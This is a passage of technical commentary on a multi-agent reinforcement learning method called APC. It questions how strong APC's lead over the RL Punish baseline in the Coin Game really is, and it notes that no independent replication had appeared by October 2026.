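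RL Punish, another baseline, did surprisingly badly. It has one network for moves and another for punishments, both trained to maximise the group's total reward from the game. Agents with this goal have no reason to take each other's coins, even without punishment. In earlier experiments by Kong and colleagues, agents trained on the group's total reward did better than LASE in the Coin Game. Yet Tang and colleagues report that all the baselines except D3C, LOLA, the influence method and the norm classifier kept collecting coins selfishly, which would include RL Punish. Its punishments may have disrupted learning, or it may have needed more tuning. Either way, APC's lead over RL Punish is weak evidence that inferring defection is better than learning from the group's reward.

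As of October 2026, no independent replication or published criticism of APC seems to have appeared.
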